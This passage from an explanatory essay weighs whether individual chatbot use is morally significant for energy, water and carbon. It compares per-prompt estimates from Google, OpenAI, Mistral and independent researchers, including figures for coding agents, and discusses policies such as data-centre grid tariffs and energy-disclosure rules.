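Bowman holds that an action is wrong if it causes harm that the person could have avoided, however small the harm and whatever good comes with it. He therefore can't defend chatbots by pointing to what users gain, as Ritchie does. He holds people responsible only for consequences they could reasonably foresee.

He finds the argument from electricity and water weak. Using electricity does not in itself harm anyone, and whether a prompt adds to emissions depends on the source of the power. A duty based on energy use would also disappear if models became efficient enough. Data centres do cause harm, but he thinks one person's prompts have no effect on whether companies build them.

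He says that blaming a model for slop is like blaming the water when somebody blocks the sinks in your house and leaves the taps running. A researcher who submits a thoughtless machine-written paper is responsible for wasting the reviewers' time. Such papers may give a journal good reason to ban machine-written submissions, but they don't give a careful user any reason to stop using models.

An argument about power does persuade Bowman. Companies keep building data centres, sometimes with carbon-intensive generators, and take scarce water from people who need it. They push AI into web search, customer service and decisions about whom to arrest. They also want to replace skilled workers with machines that only the companies own. Bowman concludes that people have a duty to deny the industry power, for example by not repeating its claims uncritically. He gives talks, works on university policy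 and has spent about $10 on AI.

Bowman's answer on slop works for the careless researcher, but not for the Linux mailing list, where people who reported real bugs weren't careless and together still overwhelmed the maintainers. His answer on electricity is weaker by his own rules. If even a tiny harm is wrong, then so is a prompt that causes a little gas to be burned, and anyone can foresee that some of the electricity will come from gas. Uncertainty about the power source doesn't reduce the expected emissions to zero. Someone who weighs harms against benefits can easily excuse 0.28 g of carbon dioxide, but Bowman has ruled out that kind of weighing.

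### What a universal boycott would do

Bowman claims that the AI industry would keep all the power it has now even if everyone boycotted it, because investors and lenders fund it and customers bring in comparatively little. He adds that most subscriptions seem to lose money, so a boycott might even leave companies better off.

OpenAI's customers covered nearly half of its costs in the third quarter of 2026. The company took in $10 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier, and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). Bowman is right that the company still depends on investors and that some users cost it money. About eleven in twelve of ChatGPT's weekly users pay nothing, and if a few million of them left, OpenAI would save on computing.

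But a boycott by everyone would take away both the $10 billion and the investors' reason for covering the rest, which is that they expect customers to pay more later. Bowman himself attributes the industry's power to its promise to cut employers' labour costs. "Every human on earth" includes employers, and the promise would give the industry no power if none of them bought its products.

He concedes much of this in an addendum, where he calls it "a pretty compelling argument" that mere use may produce figures that support further investment. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* describes daily active users as a key measure of success for OpenAI, which fits Joshi's reason for refusing to add to the industry's statistics. So the claim about a universal boycott fails, but the claim about one person is stronger, because no investor will notice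 if one user in a billion leaves.

### The personal carbon footprint

A personal carbon footprint is the total greenhouse gas emissions from one person's way of life. The oil company BP helped popularize the idea with advertisements in the mid-2000s, and critics have long complained that it shifts attention away from the companies that sell fuel and toward the people who buy it.

Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025), in *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, think the same thing is happening with AI. They compare the fans who attacked Taylor Swift over her alleged use of AI in a music video with the people who called Greta Thunberg a hypocrite for using plastic bottles. When Altman said that politeness to chatbots wastes money and computing, some people called on users to be less polite, and researchers worked out the energy cost of a thank-you.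 Meanwhile, companies design chatbots to suggest follow-up questions, which encourages more use. Maitra and colleagues also object to reporting energy per query, because it makes the problem look like the user's responsibility. That objection also applies to Masley, although he counts watt-hours per prompt to tell people not to worry.

Citing studies of the climate debate, they argue, as Masley does, that public attention is limited and that talk of personal virtue often crowds out talk of politics. Masley wants that attention to go to a cleaner grid, while they want it to go to compensation, product recalls and new laws. They still hold some users responsible, and think courts were right to penalise lawyers who cited false information from chatbots.

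Matthew Roling runs a climate academy at Northwestern University's Kellogg School of Management. In Kellogg Insight's *Should I Feel Guilty about Using AI?* (2025), he puts a query at about 5 g of carbon dioxide and a hamburger at 2 to 3 kg. His figure for a query is almost 18 times Masley's, but one hamburger still equals 400 to 600 queries. He wants regulators to set standards for energy efficiency, water use and the siting of data centres. He also thinks companies that buy AI have influence that individuals lack. He once worked with a video-game producer who considered the servers' carbon intensity when choosing a cloud supplier.

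Gilbert estimates that individuals' use of language models may be as little as 3% of all AI use, and that AI takes 14% of the energy data centres use. If that 3% of use took 3% of AI's energy, which is only a guess, individuals would account for about 0.4% of data centres' energy. The figures date from May 2025, and AI has grown a great deal since. His other argument, which has held up better, concerns how developers build their models, something users can't do anything about. Developers are in a race and believe they can't spare time for energy efficiency, although they could cut the electricity for training by two-thirds, and they end up with nearly identical models.

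Users also can't choose where data centres are built. In 2023 the head of Nammo, an ammunition maker, said it couldn't expand a plant in Norway to supply Ukraine because a data centre serving TikTok had taken all the spare electricity in the area. TikTok's users had no way of knowing this.

The case for looking to companies is stronger for chatbots than for carbon footprints, because users have less control. A driver chooses the car and how far to drive it, while a chatbot user decides whether to send the prompt and sometimes which model answers it. The company chooses the chips, the site and the power contract.

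### The inaction triangle

Companies can reply that they build for the customers they expect. Rottenberg, Feys and Van der Perre (2026), in *The environmental impact of ICT*, describe where such replies lead using the "inaction triangle", a model they credit to Pierre Peyretou. Citizens blame technology companies for weak climate ambitions, companies answer that they only meet the needs of customers and other stakeholders, and politicians say they follow the wishes of citizens. Each has a good reason to wait for somebody else, so nobody acts. Rottenberg and colleagues think the solution is for all of them to act at the same time. They give users tips, such as choosing small models and asking for concise answers, but say they don't want to make anyone feel guilty.

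The companies' excuse that they are meeting demand is only partly true, because they also create some of it. *Imposing AI* (2025) collects examples of apps that switch AI features on by default or make them hard to refuse. The sports app Strava added AI comments to people's activities without offering a way to turn them off. Notion, a note-taking program, puts an AI summary field into every new database, and the user has to delete it. If this is common, companies' own settings produce part of what they call demand. The citizens' excuse is also only partly true, since many people open a chatbot because they want to.

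The public mostly looks to governments and companies. For *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026), Li, Bickersteth and colleagues asked 960 Americans who should deal with the potential harms of generative AI. People answered in their own words and often named more than one group; 48.9% mentioned governments and regulators, 46.7% AI companies, 11.6% users and 7.1% the general public. The question covered all kinds of harm, but people tended to divide responsibility much as Bowman does, looking to governments and companies on the use of resources and to users on checking what a chatbot tells them. In an earlier American survey that Li and colleagues cite, however, people gave governments and individuals significantly more responsibility than corporations. The answer seems to depend on how researchers ask the question, and the majority view could be wrong in any case.

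A more useful way to compare users, companies and governments is by how much electricity or carbon one decision by each would save. Researchers have begun to test this for users, and utilities have some figures on companies.

### Showing people what their prompts use

In *GPTFootprint*, Graves, Peng and colleagues (2025) describe a browser extension they built that shows ChatGPT users their energy and water use as hours of a light bulb and cups of water, with a pop-up suggesting a break after every seven queries. Nine students used it for a week. They said they had learned a lot, and several felt guilty, but their total number of queries rose by 18.6%. Four people sent fewer, one sent the same number and four sent more, including one who had a lot of necessary writing to do and whose use rose by 1,500%. With so few people, one person's busy week can determine the result. Total use didn't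 fall even though the extension exaggerated the energy used, assuming 2.9 Wh per query, more than eight times Altman's figure.

Labels work better when people only have to choose between two models. In *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, Klesel and Messer (2026) offered 365 British adults a model with five stars for performance and another with three. When participants saw only the stars, 4.7% picked the lower-rated model. When they also saw an F for energy efficiency on the higher-rated model and a B on the other, 39.3% did. Both were GPT-4o mini, so the choice saved no energy. People who picked the model labelled as greener were less satisfied with it. Klesel and Messer plausibly attribute this to low expectations, but participants chose their own model, so those who picked the greener one may have been harder to please. They didn't send significantly more or longer prompts than the others,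 although the study was too small to rule out a modest difference.

Patkar, Rani and colleagues (2026), in *From Perception to Action*, gave eleven people a chatbot with three modes and showed them energy estimates before and after each prompt. The trial covered five days of ordinary use, a harder test of whether people will choose an efficient model than a ten-minute experiment. Participants used the energy-efficient mode for 55.8% of 278 prompts, which the researchers estimate cut energy use by 46.8% compared with sending everything to the strongest model. But there was no control group, so we don't know whether participants would otherwise have used the strongest model every time. The researchers also recruited them through their own contacts. Participants' prompts didn't get shorter. The estimated saving for all eleven people over the five days was 145 Wh, enough to run an electric oven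 for about two minutes and slightly less than Hausfather's estimate for one of his prompts to a programming agent.

People lose interest in saving energy when it means waiting. In *When LLMs Slow Down* (Kim, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 89 computer science students chose among "eco modes" that reduced estimated emissions by, for example, having a chip process many requests together. They chose the mildest mode in about 45% of interactions and the slowest in under 5%. The slowest mode took roughly ten times as long to generate each word or part of a word. Students who cared most about the environment were more willing to use eco modes at first, but they also gave up when the delays grew. The students were taking a compulsory ethics course at the time, so other users may be even less patient.

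These experiments measured what people clicked and typed. The energy figures come from models and assumptions, because none of the researchers metered a data centre. The results suggest that a label can lead a fair number of people to use a smaller model if they give up little by doing so, but they provide no evidence that people will send fewer prompts.

### The model people get without choosing

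Most people don't read labels or change settings. Willison notes that many ChatGPT users stayed with the default model, GPT-4o, for a year, although OpenAI had released better ones. With GPT-5, OpenAI introduced a router, a program that selects a model for each prompt. Use of reasoning models, which consume considerably more energy, then rose from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers, according to Altman.

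No footprint display has been tried on nearly that many people, and this change increased energy use. OpenAI later withdrew the router for free users and those on its cheapest plan, who now have to select a reasoning model by hand. The company told WIRED that these users preferred the standard chat, and The Decoder adds that the router had been expensive to run. OpenAI thus moved many people towards energy-intensive models and later moved many of them back. The evidence has gaps, since GPT-5 itself was new when the figures rose and OpenAI hasn't said how much electricity the change used. Still, it supports those who look to companies, because few of these users had made any decision about energy.

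Designers could also save energy by changing defaults. Utz (2026), in *Environmental Slow AI*, notes that the image generator Midjourney makes four pictures per prompt by default and that ChatGPT often answers simple factual questions with several paragraphs. She proposes smaller outputs, on-screen energy figures and a pause before energy-intensive operations. Making one picture instead of four would cut the work by three-quarters if people accepted the first picture, but by much less if they kept asking for another. Utz hasn't measured the effect of her proposals. She also acknowledges the criticism that "slow" movements shift responsibility onto consumers. That criticism applies more to the energy figures and pauses than to the smaller default outputs.

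### Rules on reporting energy use

Gilbert and Roling both want governments to make AI companies disclose their electricity and water use. The European Union's AI Act goes part of the way. Since August 2025, it has required developers of new general-purpose models to document the models' energy use, or an estimate of it, and to give the figure to regulators who ask. They don't have to publish it. Klesel and Messer also cite two articles of the Act on energy, but one concerns technical standards and the other voluntary codes of conduct. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, recommends standard measures of energy use over an AI system's whole life. Luccioni's AI Energy Score already rates more than 166 models, but it is a voluntary scheme for researchers and developers.

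Nobody has yet shown that such rules reduce AI's energy use. Experience elsewhere suggests the effect on consumers would be modest. Households that learn how their energy use compares with their neighbours' typically cut it by about 2%. Publication might do more through large customers, like Roling's video-game producer, who can switch suppliers. It would also let outsiders work out the companies' true carbon footprint, which is Gilbert's aim, and give regulators the information Roling thinks they need to guide the companies.

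### Charging data centres for the grid

A company may request as much power for a data centre as a city uses, and the utility has to build lines and substations before the data centre opens. If the project shrinks or never opens, other customers may have to pay for the equipment through their bills. In July 2025 Ohio's utility regulator, PUCO, ordered the state's largest utility, AEP Ohio, to write a separate tariff (a schedule of prices and conditions) for data centres. According to Power Magazine's *Regulator Approves AEP Ohio's Landmark Data Center Tariff*, large new data centres must pay for at least 85% of the electricity they sign up for, whether they use it or not, for up to 12 years. A company that reserves 100 megawatts and uses 40 pays for 85. It also owes a fee if it leaves early.

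Before the tariff, 50 customers had asked AEP Ohio for 30 gigawatts, about three times New York City's peak demand (Tomich, *Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs*, 2026). When the utility went back to them, customers were willing to pay for an engineering study, the first step, for projects totalling only about 13 gigawatts (The Marietta Times, *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working*, 2026). By February 2026 companies had signed contracts for 5.6 gigawatts, more than 80% below the original 30.

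This is the clearest measured effect of any of these policies, but it is only an effect on requests. AEP Ohio says the tariff filtered out speculative projects, many of which might never have used any electricity. Others may have moved to another state. New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts 'right-sized load' as data center pipeline shrinks further* puts the utility's total agreements with data centres at nearly 18 gigawatts, so it still expects enormous demand. The tariff has made forecasts more reliable and reduced the risk of building lines that nobody uses. It is unknown whether it has reduced data centres' electricity use or emissions.

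Other places are copying the approach. *Large-load tariffs increasingly rely on upfront payments, exit fees, ramp schedules* (Martucci, 2026) reports research from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory showing a sharp rise in such tariffs, active and proposed, since early 2025. In September 2026 the US House of Representatives passed a bill to limit the costs that data centres shift onto other customers. *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts* (Howland, 2026) cites analysts who thought the bill would mostly reinforce what states were already doing and was unlikely to pass the Senate before the midterm elections.

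Even a well-designed charge won't recover all of the cost. A utility can easily trace a new local substation to one data centre, but it is much harder to say who should pay for upgrades that serve a whole region, as *Are data centers really paying their share?* (Paullin, 2026) explains in discussing a deal between Google and an Indiana utility. A grid charge also doesn't apply to data centres that stay off the grid. *Keep Data Centers On The Grid* (Pomerantz, 2026) describes a 7.6-gigawatt data centre that Amazon is developing in West Texas with its own gas-fired power supply, because utilities are slow to connect such large customers. The site would need more power than all the projects that have signed up under Ohio's tariff combined, and if Amazon builds all of it, it would probably become the largest single source of carbon emissions in the United States. Pomerantz wants governments to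 offer faster connections to data centres that operate and pay for their power in ways that benefit the grid's other customers.

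## What one use costs in energy, water and carbon

Google is the only developer of a leading chatbot that has explained in detail how it worked out a prompt's energy use, water use and carbon emissions. Its paper, *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025), estimates that the median text prompt to the Gemini app in May 2025 used 0.24 Wh of electricity and 0.26 millilitres of water, and emitted 0.03 g of carbon dioxide equivalent. Carbon dioxide equivalent is the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming as all the greenhouse gases emitted.

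### From the power supply to the prompt

Elsworth and colleagues metered the power supplies of the servers that run Gemini, along with the smaller models that sort and route its prompts. The specialised AI chips do most of the work. Each server also has a host computer, whose ordinary processor and memory keep the chips supplied. Google keeps spare servers switched on for busy periods and breakdowns, and these use electricity while they wait. Finally, the building needs power for cooling and for converting the current, which in Google's data centres adds about 9% to what the computers use. The researchers added all this up over a day or more and divided it by the number of prompts:

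0.14 Wh (AI chips) + 0.06 (host computers) + 0.02 (idle servers) + 0.02 (building) = 0.24 Wh

Energy estimates depend heavily on what they include. One team got 0.10 Wh when it counted only the chips, and only in the most efficient tenth of data centres. Outside researchers can often count only the chips. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs across Benchmarks, Reasoning Modes* (2026), which tested models that anyone can download, left out cooling, power-supply losses and the idle time between runs.

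To get from energy to water, Google multiplies by the amount its data centres evaporate, 1.15 litres per kilowatt-hour of computing. It leaves the building's own electricity out of this step:

0.22 Wh × 1.15 ml per Wh ≈ 0.25 ml

The published 0.26 ml, about five drops, presumably comes from unrounded inputs. To estimate carbon emissions, the company multiplies the full 0.24 Wh by 94 g per kilowatt-hour, which gives 0.023 g, and adds 0.010 g for making the hardware.

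Google also reports that the energy for its median prompt fell 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025. It attributes a 23-fold fall to better models and a further 1.4-fold fall to keeping its machines busier. A median of 0.24 Wh in May 2025 implies about 8 Wh a year earlier. That is well above the 3 Wh estimate that people now dismiss as an exaggeration, although that estimate was for a different company's chatbot.

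Part of the fall could come from the way Google calculates its median. It works out the average energy per prompt for each model, ranks the models by that average, and uses the average of the model that answers the middle prompt as the "median". If Google moves enough prompts from a large model to a small one, the median can drop suddenly, even if neither model has become more efficient. This saves energy, but the median may fall much more than the total.

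### Why a low median can hide a high total

Joshi objects that Google's paper has "scale" in its title but gives the footprint of only one typical query. Google says a small share of prompts uses a disproportionate amount of energy, and Joshi thinks Google could easily have published the mean and the range as well.

An invented set of 100 prompts shows why he minds. Suppose 90 go to a fast model that uses 0.3 Wh for each. Another nine go to a reasoning model at 5 Wh each, and one starts an agent that uses 150 Wh:

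total = (90 × 0.3) + (9 × 5) + (1 × 150) = 222 Wh

mean = 222 ÷ 100 ≈ 2.2 Wh

median = 0.3 Wh

The mean is more than seven times the median. If the agent's job took twice as much energy, the mean would rise to 3.7 Wh and the median wouldn't change.

Google replies that a few extreme prompts make the mean a poor guide to what a typical user causes. The median is useful to someone who wants to know about her own short question, but multiplying it by a billion prompts doesn't give their total energy use. Google's method leaves out somewhat less than Joshi suggests, because a long prompt to the middle model still raises that model's average. It leaves out the energy used by prompts sent to more energy-intensive models, and nobody outside Google knows how many of those there are. David Mytton, who writes about sustainable computing and mostly admires the study, would like the company to publish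 percentiles and the energy used per token, a word or piece of a word that a model reads or writes (Mytton, in *The environmental impact of Google Gemini AI text prompts*).

In *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and six colleagues at Microsoft (2025) simulated how far the average energy use per query might exceed the median. They estimate a median of 0.31 Wh for an ordinary query to a large model, but 0.73 gigawatt-hours for a billion such queries, or 0.73 Wh each. The average is higher because some answers are much longer than the median and because the researchers add 31% for spare machines, networking and uneven demand. If one query in ten needs long reasoning, the average rises to 1.7 Wh. Multiplying the median by a billion would miss more than half the total in the first case and about four-fifths in the second.

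Altman called his figure of 0.34 Wh an average, which in principle makes it suitable for calculating a total. But he didn't explain how OpenAI calculated it or what it includes. Couch complains that neither company says how many tokens its typical prompt has, and that it is unclear whether web searches count.

### Power stations, clean-power purchases and training

Google counts only the water that evaporates at its data centres, but Mytton points out that generating the electricity usually takes more. Masley estimates 2 ml per prompt, most of it at power stations, which is nearly eight times Google's figure. Google's narrower count is defensible because its study is meant to cover what the company controls, and Google doesn't run the power stations. But a user who wants to know how much water her prompt consumes needs to include the water used there too.

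The carbon figure depends on whether Google counts the clean electricity it buys. The grids that supply its data centres emitted an average of 345 g per kilowatt-hour in 2024. Google subtracted 251 g for its clean electricity purchases, which left the 94 g in its calculation. Without that credit, the prompt causes about 0.09 g instead of 0.03 g. Mytton thinks the credit is justified in an average for the whole company, but wants the figure without it reported too, partly because critics can otherwise say that Google is hiding its emissions. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (Bistline and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the carbon-accounting company Watershed, also recommends reporting both.

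People disagree about whether to credit companies for the clean electricity they buy. Doing so gives companies a reason to pay for wind and solar farms. But a data centre may buy a year's worth of solar power and still run on gas every night, and the clean electricity may come from a different region. Bistline and colleagues mention a third method, which counts the emissions of power stations built to meet growing demand. They think it may suit a fast-growing industry better in theory, although few people use it and experts disagree about how to do it.

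The study also leaves out training, and any correction for that is rough, because companies keep secret how much use each model gets. Bistline and colleagues assume that training a leading model emits 10,000 tonnes and that the model then processes 100 trillion tokens in its lifetime:

10,000 tonnes ÷ 100 trillion tokens = 0.1 g per thousand tokens

If the company replaces the model after a tenth of that use, the share rises to 1 g. In their worked example of a small financial company, training makes up 32% to 56% of the emissions from its AI use, depending on the lifetime they assume. Ostrovsky reports that AI companies use many times as much computing on experiments and models they never release as on the final training run. In July 2026, he estimated that a 100-word message to a free chatbot uses 0.6 Wh, including a share of the energy for developing the model.

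These corrections account for most of the gap between Google's 0.03 g and Masley's 0.28 g, since Masley includes training and gives no credit for clean-power purchases. They matter a great deal when comparing two companies, but should hardly affect a person's decision to ask a chatbot for a recipe.

### "Ten times a search" and the bottle of water

The claim that a ChatGPT prompt uses ten times as much energy as a web search combines two figures published 14 years apart. In 2009, Google said that a search used 0.3 Wh. In 2023, Alex de Vries estimated in the journal *Joule* that a ChatGPT prompt used about 3 Wh. He had to base his estimate on chip specifications, the reported size of GPT-3.5 and assumptions about the length of prompts and answers.

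Estimates of this kind tend to come out too high because they miss how companies share a server among users. Take a server with eight AI chips that draws 7 kilowatts, close to the average that Oviedo and colleagues assume. Suppose it produces 2,000 tokens a second for all its users together. An answer of 300 tokens then takes up 0.15 seconds of its time:

7,000 W × 0.15 s = 1,050 joules ≈ 0.29 Wh

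The building's overhead brings this to about 0.32 Wh. If the same server handled one person at a time, produced 100 tokens a second and still drew 7 kilowatts, the answer would take three seconds and use 20 times as much energy. (Both speeds are invented.) Engineers call serving many people at once "batching", and Oviedo and colleagues find that estimates ignoring it and similar techniques are 4 to 20 times too high. They work for a company that sells AI, but tests by outsiders support their finding. When the ML.ENERGY benchmark imitated real serving conditions, it measured far less energy for the same open model than AI Energy Score, which sends models one prompt at a time.

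In early 2025 Josh You of Epoch AI redid the calculation for GPT-4o, a newer model on newer chips, and got 0.3 Wh. Altman gave a figure of 0.34 Wh in June, and Google reported 0.24 Wh in August. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026), a database of 134 published estimates, finds that five figures for ordinary production chatbots agree to within a factor of 1.8. Two of the five come from the companies and three from modelling.

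By these estimates, a prompt uses about as much energy as a Google search did in 2009. Nobody has published a newer figure for a search, and Oviedo and colleagues think the old one is probably too high for today. So a prompt may still use several times as much energy as a search does today, but there is no good evidence for any particular ratio.

The bottle-of-water figure comes from *Making AI less "thirsty"*, a paper by Shaolei Ren and his colleagues. They estimated that GPT-3, a model from 2020, consumed half a litre of water for every 10 to 50 medium-length answers when running in Microsoft's American data centres, or 10 to 50 ml per answer. One bottle therefore covered a fairly long conversation. Altman now gives a figure of about 0.3 ml for a ChatGPT query, again without explaining how he got it.

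A study by the French company Mistral gives a reason to doubt that the old figure was wrong by a factor of a hundred. In July 2025 Mistral published a life-cycle analysis of its model Mistral Large 2, carried out with the consultancy Carbone 4 and France's environment agency, ADEME. Such an analysis includes the effects of manufacturing the equipment as well as running it. Mistral reported 1.14 g of carbon dioxide equivalent and 45 ml of water for a 400-token answer. At that rate, half a litre of water is enough for about eleven answers, which is within Ren's range.

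Elsworth and colleagues present their figure of 0.26 ml of water as orders of magnitude below Mistral's 45 ml, but they count only water that evaporates on site. Mistral hasn't published its energy use per answer, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from Mistral counting more water uses and how much from its service being less efficient.

### Reasoning, pictures and video

The Google study covers only text prompts. Joshi considers this omission significant, because Google promotes its video generator heavily and could measure that too. The table gives the best available figures for other uses. The carbon figures are the central energy estimates multiplied by 341 g per kilowatt-hour, the American grid average that Bistline and colleagues use. They exclude hardware and are only a rough guide, because some regional grids in the United States are more than five times as carbon-intensive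 as others.

| Use | Energy in Wh (range) | Carbon in g | Date and type of evidence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 (0.16–0.99) | 0.12 | 2025–26, company figures and models | Bahi |
| Short chat answer, with a share of development | 0.6 | 0.20 | July 2026, estimate | Ostrovsky |
| Question about a long document | 2.9 (2.5–6.0) | 1.0 | 2025, models | Bahi |
| Reasoning answer | 4.7 (1.1–34) | 1.6 | 2025–26, models | Bahi |
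| Reasoning answer of about 5,000 tokens | 3.9 (2.2–7.1) | 1.3 | 2025, simulation | Oviedo and colleagues |
| One image | 1.2 (0.63–13) | 0.4 | 2024–25, tests of open models | Bahi |
| One short video clip | 124 (4.3–944) | 42 | 2025, tests of open models | Bahi |
| One prompt to a coding agent | 150 (60–290) | 51 | August 2026, one user's logs | Hausfather |
| One coding session | 41 | 14 | January 2026, one user's logs | Couch |
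| One coding session | 600 (250–1,200) | 205 | August 2026, one user's logs | Hausfather |
| A day of coding with agents | 1,300 | 440 | January 2026, one user's logs | Couch |
| A day of coding with agents | 3,000 (1,200–5,900) | 1,020 | August 2026, one user's logs | Hausfather |

A reasoning model uses more energy mainly because it writes out its working, which the user may never see. Oviedo and colleagues assume a median of 5,000 tokens for such a reply, against 300 for ordinary chat, and find that energy use rises about 13-fold. The ML.ENERGY benchmark measured 7.45 Wh for a typical reply from DeepSeek-R1, an open Chinese reasoning model, on recent Nvidia chips. The model's replies averaged more than 11,000 tokens.

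Bahi's figure of 4.7 Wh may be too high. Nine of the ten estimates behind it come from one modelling study, *How hungry is AI?*, which also estimated that a medium-length Gemini prompt uses 1.6 to 2.2 Wh, seven to nine times what Google later measured for its median prompt. Still, a reasoning answer very likely uses several times as much energy as a short chat answer, and probably more than ten times as much.

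Energy estimates for video are far less certain. Bahi's central figure is the median of three estimates, which range from 4.3 Wh, for a model small enough to run on a single chip, to 944 Wh, for a newer version of the open model CogVideoX. The models also make clips of different lengths and quality. None of the image or video figures in the database is newer than 2025, and no company has published a measurement for a leading commercial video generator. A clip could use anything from about ten to nearly 3,000 times the energy of a short chat answer, so Ritchie's caution about video is reasonable, but nobody can yet give a useful estimate.

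### Why agents use so much

When Couch opened the coding agent Claude Code, its instructions and tool descriptions came to almost 20,000 tokens before he had typed anything. He then asked it to familiarise itself with a project. The model requested a list of files, his laptop sent the list back, and the model processed the whole conversation again before choosing its next step. In this way, one short message led to five or ten large queries. His median session processed about 590,000 tokens over 24 requests to the model, five of which he had typed.

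Couch knew how many tokens he used but not how much energy each one took, because Anthropic doesn't publish that. He started from Epoch AI's estimate of 40 Wh for a query with a very long input and assumed that energy per token is proportional to Anthropic's prices, so that a token the model writes uses five times as much as one it reads. He calls that step "pretty silly". As a check, he multiplied his energy use per dollar by Anthropic's revenue at the time and got 85 megawatts. Josh You had separately estimated that the company used more than 80 megawatts for inference, so Couch's figure is at least plausible.

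Hausfather's 150 Wh per prompt depends mostly on the energy for text that the model has already read. Computers can store the results of earlier reading in a cache, and using them again takes less energy than reading the text afresh. Each of his prompts processed about 2.9 million tokens, and 96% of those came from the cache. With Watershed's energy figures, and the assumption that a cached token takes a tenth of the energy of a new one, the calculation for one prompt is roughly:

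cached text: 2.78 million tokens × 32 Wh per million = 89 Wh

new text: 0.10 million × 320 Wh per million = 33 Wh

output: 0.012 million × 960 Wh per million = 11 Wh

These add up to 133 Wh, or nearly 150 Wh with the building's overhead. The result drops to about 60 Wh if a cached token takes only 1% of the energy of a new one, and rises to about 290 Wh if it takes 25%. His whole range comes from varying this percentage, which is unpublished. He also tried Couch's energy figures and a third set, and all the results for his eight weeks fell between 70 and 330 kWh.

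The two men's sessions differ in energy use by a factor of about 15, mainly because Hausfather's were much bigger, at around ten million tokens each. Their estimates of energy per token are similar, at 60 to 70 Wh per million tokens, but this agreement is weak confirmation because both assume that cached tokens take a tenth of the energy. Both men are unusually heavy users. According to Ostrovsky, more than 90% of Americans who use AI use free chatbots, and the first rows of the table are the relevant ones for them.

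In a laboratory study at KAIST, a South Korean university, some agent queries used up to 136.5 times as much energy as chatbot queries, according to *La IA agéntica promete hacer tareas completas por nosotros* (Parolari, 2026). One reason is that chips stay switched on while the agent waits for a program to finish. Boettiger reports multiples of 62 to 137 for two agent designs, apparently from the same research. *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference*, a review from November 2026, still describes the energy use of agents as largely unexplored.

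If the data centres that run Claude Code evaporate water at Google's rate, one of Hausfather's prompts uses about 160 ml on site, and three use about as much as the famous bottle holds. But a prompt to an agent can ask for anything from renaming a file to a morning's analysis, so Hausfather compares counting prompts to measuring driving by the number of trips. The November review suggests measuring energy per successful task instead. An agent that uses 150 Wh per attempt and fails half the time uses an average of 300 Wh for each task it completes, enough to run Hausfather's laptop, which draws about 50 watts, for six hours.

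## What all the uses add up to, worldwide and locally

ChatGPT's text messages probably use about half a terawatt-hour of electricity a year. At Altman's 0.34 Wh each, the 2.5 billion messages a day of mid-2025 came to about 0.3 TWh a year. If ChatGPT now handles about 4.3 billion a day, as its growth in users suggests, the total is

4.3 billion × 0.34 Wh × 365 days ≈ 0.53 TWh

That much electricity would supply about 50,000 American households. The world's data centres used 485 TWh in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026). So ChatGPT's messages use about 0.1% as much electricity as all data centres.

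This estimate could easily be too low. At Oviedo and colleagues' average of 1.7 Wh, which allows for some long reasoning, the same messages would use 2.7 TWh, and other companies also run chatbots. Like Ritchie, the IEA assumes 10 billion queries a day at 1 Wh each, or roughly 3.6 TWh a year. People type about that many queries a day into all the world's search engines. Even if a chatbot answered every one, it would use less than 1% of the electricity that data centres use.

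Multiplying the higher message count by the higher energy per message gives 6.2 TWh a year, or 1.3% of the electricity that data centres use. To reach 5%, people would have to send about 39 billion messages a day at 1.7 Wh each, which is nearly five for every person on Earth. Text chat therefore can't account for most of data centres' electricity use.

### Counting servers instead of prompts

The IEA gets its total of 485 TWh without counting any prompts. It starts from the number of servers that manufacturers ship each year and estimates how many are still running. It then works out each server's average power:

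average power = idle power + utilisation × (maximum power − idle power)

Suppose a server draws 3 kilowatts when idle and 10 at full load. If its average utilisation is 60%, it draws 7.2 kilowatts on average. Cooling and other data centre overheads add 38%, the IEA's world average for 2025, which brings the total to just under 10 kilowatts, or 87 megawatt-hours a year. Adding up all the servers, along with storage and network equipment, gives the world total.

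This method includes work that users never see, but it can't show what the work is for. It also depends on estimates of how busy the servers are, and the IEA takes many of those from American data because information about the industry is patchy. The total is therefore uncertain, but it would have to be dozens of times too high for chat to be a large part of it.

Data centres used 17% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, while the world's total electricity use rose by 3%, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. Electricity use by AI-focused data centres, which have large numbers of specialised AI chips, rose by 50%. The IEA expects all data centres to use about 950 TWh in 2030, or around 3% of the world's electricity, up from slightly more than 1.5% in 2025.

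In the IEA's central projection, AI-focused data centres use about 465 TWh in 2030, more than three times as much as in 2025. That implies they used roughly 150 TWh in 2025 and account for about two-thirds of the growth in data centres' electricity use over the five years. The rest comes from conventional data centres, whose consumption rises by about 40%.

### Where the rest of the electricity goes

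Much of the gap between the two sums comes from computing unrelated to language models. If AI-focused data centres used about 150 TWh in 2025, other data centres used about 335 TWh. These others store files, stream films, process payments and run office software, and most were doing so before ChatGPT existed. Some also run AI, so the division is approximate.

Some of the electricity in the AI-focused part goes to training and experiments. If training takes 40%, the share Masley uses, that would be about 60 TWh, leaving 90 TWh for inference. Even the generous estimate of 6.2 TWh for chat would be about 7% of the electricity for inference. The IEA gives no percentage but thinks the balance has "shifted decisively" from training to inference.

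Some of the inference runs AI built into search engines, recommendation systems and other products, and Ritchie suspects that these uses take a large share. The IEA can't say how large, because companies don't publish how they divide their computing. But it points out that generating text would need very little of the capacity companies are trying to secure, and concludes that they must want most of it for something else.

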